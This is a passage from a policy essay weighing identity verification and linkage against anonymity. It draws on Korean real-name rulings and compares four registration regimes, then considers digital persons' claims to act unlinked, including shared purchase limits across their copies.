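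The judges also worried about what would happen to the stored data when investigators asked for it. *Welcoming the Constitutional Court's Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012), a statement by the Korean campaign group PSPD, called on internet portals to stop collecting personal information and passing it to investigators.

The court upheld narrower checks, including age and identity checks for material harmful to minors in *Identity Verification of a Person Intending to Use Materials Harmful to Juveniles* (2015). In *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022), it allowed public bodies to verify people who post on their message boards, partly because people could still criticise those bodies anonymously elsewhere. Four justices dissented, arguing that anonymous speech needs more protection in public forums. Freedom House's *Freedom on the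 Net 2013* (2013) reports that mobile phone providers still required ID numbers after the 2012 ruling.

Civil libertarians warn of function creep, in which a system built for one purpose acquires others, and several Korean proposals from 2026 show how new purposes arise. *Foreigners caught in crossfire as bill aims to unmask user nationalities* (Lee, 2026) describes a bill that would make websites show the country each user signed in from, and reports a poll in which 64 percent supported displaying users' nationality. *PPP, Reform Party leaders sponsor bill to verify online users' nationalities* (Han, 2026) describes a second bill, which would make sites verify nationality during election periods and stop foreigners without a vote from commenting on political news. In November, *Gov't weighs tighter social media restrictions for minors, targeting addictive features* (Jung, 2026) reported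 that the government was considering mandatory age checks on platforms. Protecting children is a different aim from policing insults, but each new use is easier to introduce once sites can check who their users are.

This history is weak evidence about whether linkage would catch a buyer with five accounts, because the Korean rule was meant to deter posts that were individually harmful, not to add up activity across accounts. Tracing internet addresses, the court's alternative, would also work less well against copies, since an address might lead only to a data centre with thousands of customers. The rule's drawbacks are more directly relevant, since a registry of digital minds could leak, shut out anyone without the right number, drive users abroad and be put to new uses in much the same way.

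### The case for accepting the cost

The Korean court was weighing free speech against insults and defamation. The balance would be different if the harm were an engineered pandemic. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses a restricted material to kill a million people, and that linking purchases would halve that chance. Linkage would save an average of 500 lives a year. Few people would object to letting sellers total up purchases of one material to save that many lives. Punishing people afterward, as the court preferred for illegal posts, would also come too late to prevent the deaths.

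These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If serious attackers mostly avoided the limit, as the smurfs did, and linkage reduced the risk by only 1 percent, it would save 10 lives a year. A registry could also cause an unlikely catastrophe of its own if a future government used a full record of what people bought and said to find members of a group it wanted to persecute. Any estimate that includes the unlikely catastrophes a registry might prevent has to include this one too. The argument also supports linkage only for transfers of dangerous things, not for comments on news stories.

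People who care mainly about anonymity may have a reason to accept some limits early. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception might adopt ID systems that tie a person's legal identity to a complete record of their online activity. A catastrophe could create the same pressure, and a government that already had narrow limits might see less need for stricter ones. But this works only if the limits stay narrow, and the Korean rule expanded to cover almost five times as many websites after three years.

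### Four regimes compared

The table compares four rules that a society with many digital minds could adopt. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Regime | Harms caught | People exposed | Who is excluded | Abuse by the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal real-name registration | Large totals under one name, including dangers discovered later; misses pooling and borrowed names | Everyone, in everything they do | People without papers, and minds without legal status | Very easy, since officials can search anyone |
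| Pseudonyms that a court can open | Much the same | Everyone's actions are linkable, and long records may reveal names without a court | Anyone who cannot get a pseudonym | Harder, if the court is independent |
| Anonymous limits at high-risk points | Excess purchases of listed items; misses pooling and unlisted dangers | Buyers of listed items, mostly only if they exceed the limit | People without a credential, but only from those items | Possible by lengthening the list or refusing credentials |
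| No linkage requirement | Harms visible in one act or at one target | Nobody by law, though companies may still match behaviour | Nobody by law | Little through this route |

China has gone far toward universal registration and requires platforms to collect users' real names and ID numbers. Such a system is little better at catching distributed harm than pseudonyms that a court can trace to their owners, because a monitor can add up purchases under a pseudonym just as well as under a real name. The two systems differ mainly in who can learn the buyer's identity.

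Larkin and DiResta describe a safeguard that would suit either system. Estonia lets citizens see who has looked at their personal data, when and for what purpose. A similar log could reveal that an official had looked up who was behind a pseudonym without permission, as long as the authority could not keep its own searches out of the log.

Having no requirement would not keep actions unlinked, because companies could still match their customers by behaviour.

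Anonymous limits at high-risk points seem the best starting place. They address the harms that make the security case most convincing, and a wrongful refusal does people relatively little harm. Their main weakness is that investigators can't use them to look back at a danger nobody had listed. For a few materials that could kill very large numbers of people, it may be worth adding pseudonyms that a court can open. The list would need its own safeguard, because adding an item is much easier than creating the system. A legislature could, for example, make every entry expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew it.

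### A digital person's claim to act unlinked

An AI system with no interests of its own has no claim to privacy, although the person who uses it does. A digital person, such as an emulated woman with her old memories and values, has a claim of her own. The Korean court valued anonymous speech because it lets people criticise the majority and gives a voice to those without social or political power. That reason applies to her too, perhaps more strongly if the company that runs her can pause or edit her. If she wanted to report the company's crimes, she would need anonymity more than most human whistleblowers do.

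Unlike a human, she could fork and act anonymously a thousand times at once. It would be fair to give her the same claim as a human to speak and buy things without being tracked, while requiring her copies to share a single limit on dangerous purchases. This rule affects her only if she forks, and then it only prevents her from multiplying her allowance.

The added danger from digital persons comes from secret forking, and a credential that covers all of a digital person's copies already addresses that for purchases. Reducing their privacy further would treat them as suspects because of what they run on, which would repeat the mistake the Korean court found in the real-name rule.

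Copies may also want to be unlinkable to each other. Suppose one copy escapes from an abusive owner and starts again under a new name, while its siblings stay behind. A visible lineage mark would help the owner find it, but an anonymous limit normally would not.

Compute registration for digital persons is harder to justify than restricting materials. A human who dislikes the conditions for buying a dangerous chemical can go without it, but a digital person refused computing power for lack of a credential would stop running. A register that covers digital persons should therefore never make their existence depend on having a credential. A data centre could keep a digital person running while a court settled who she was, and sellers could meanwhile refuse her the restricted materials.
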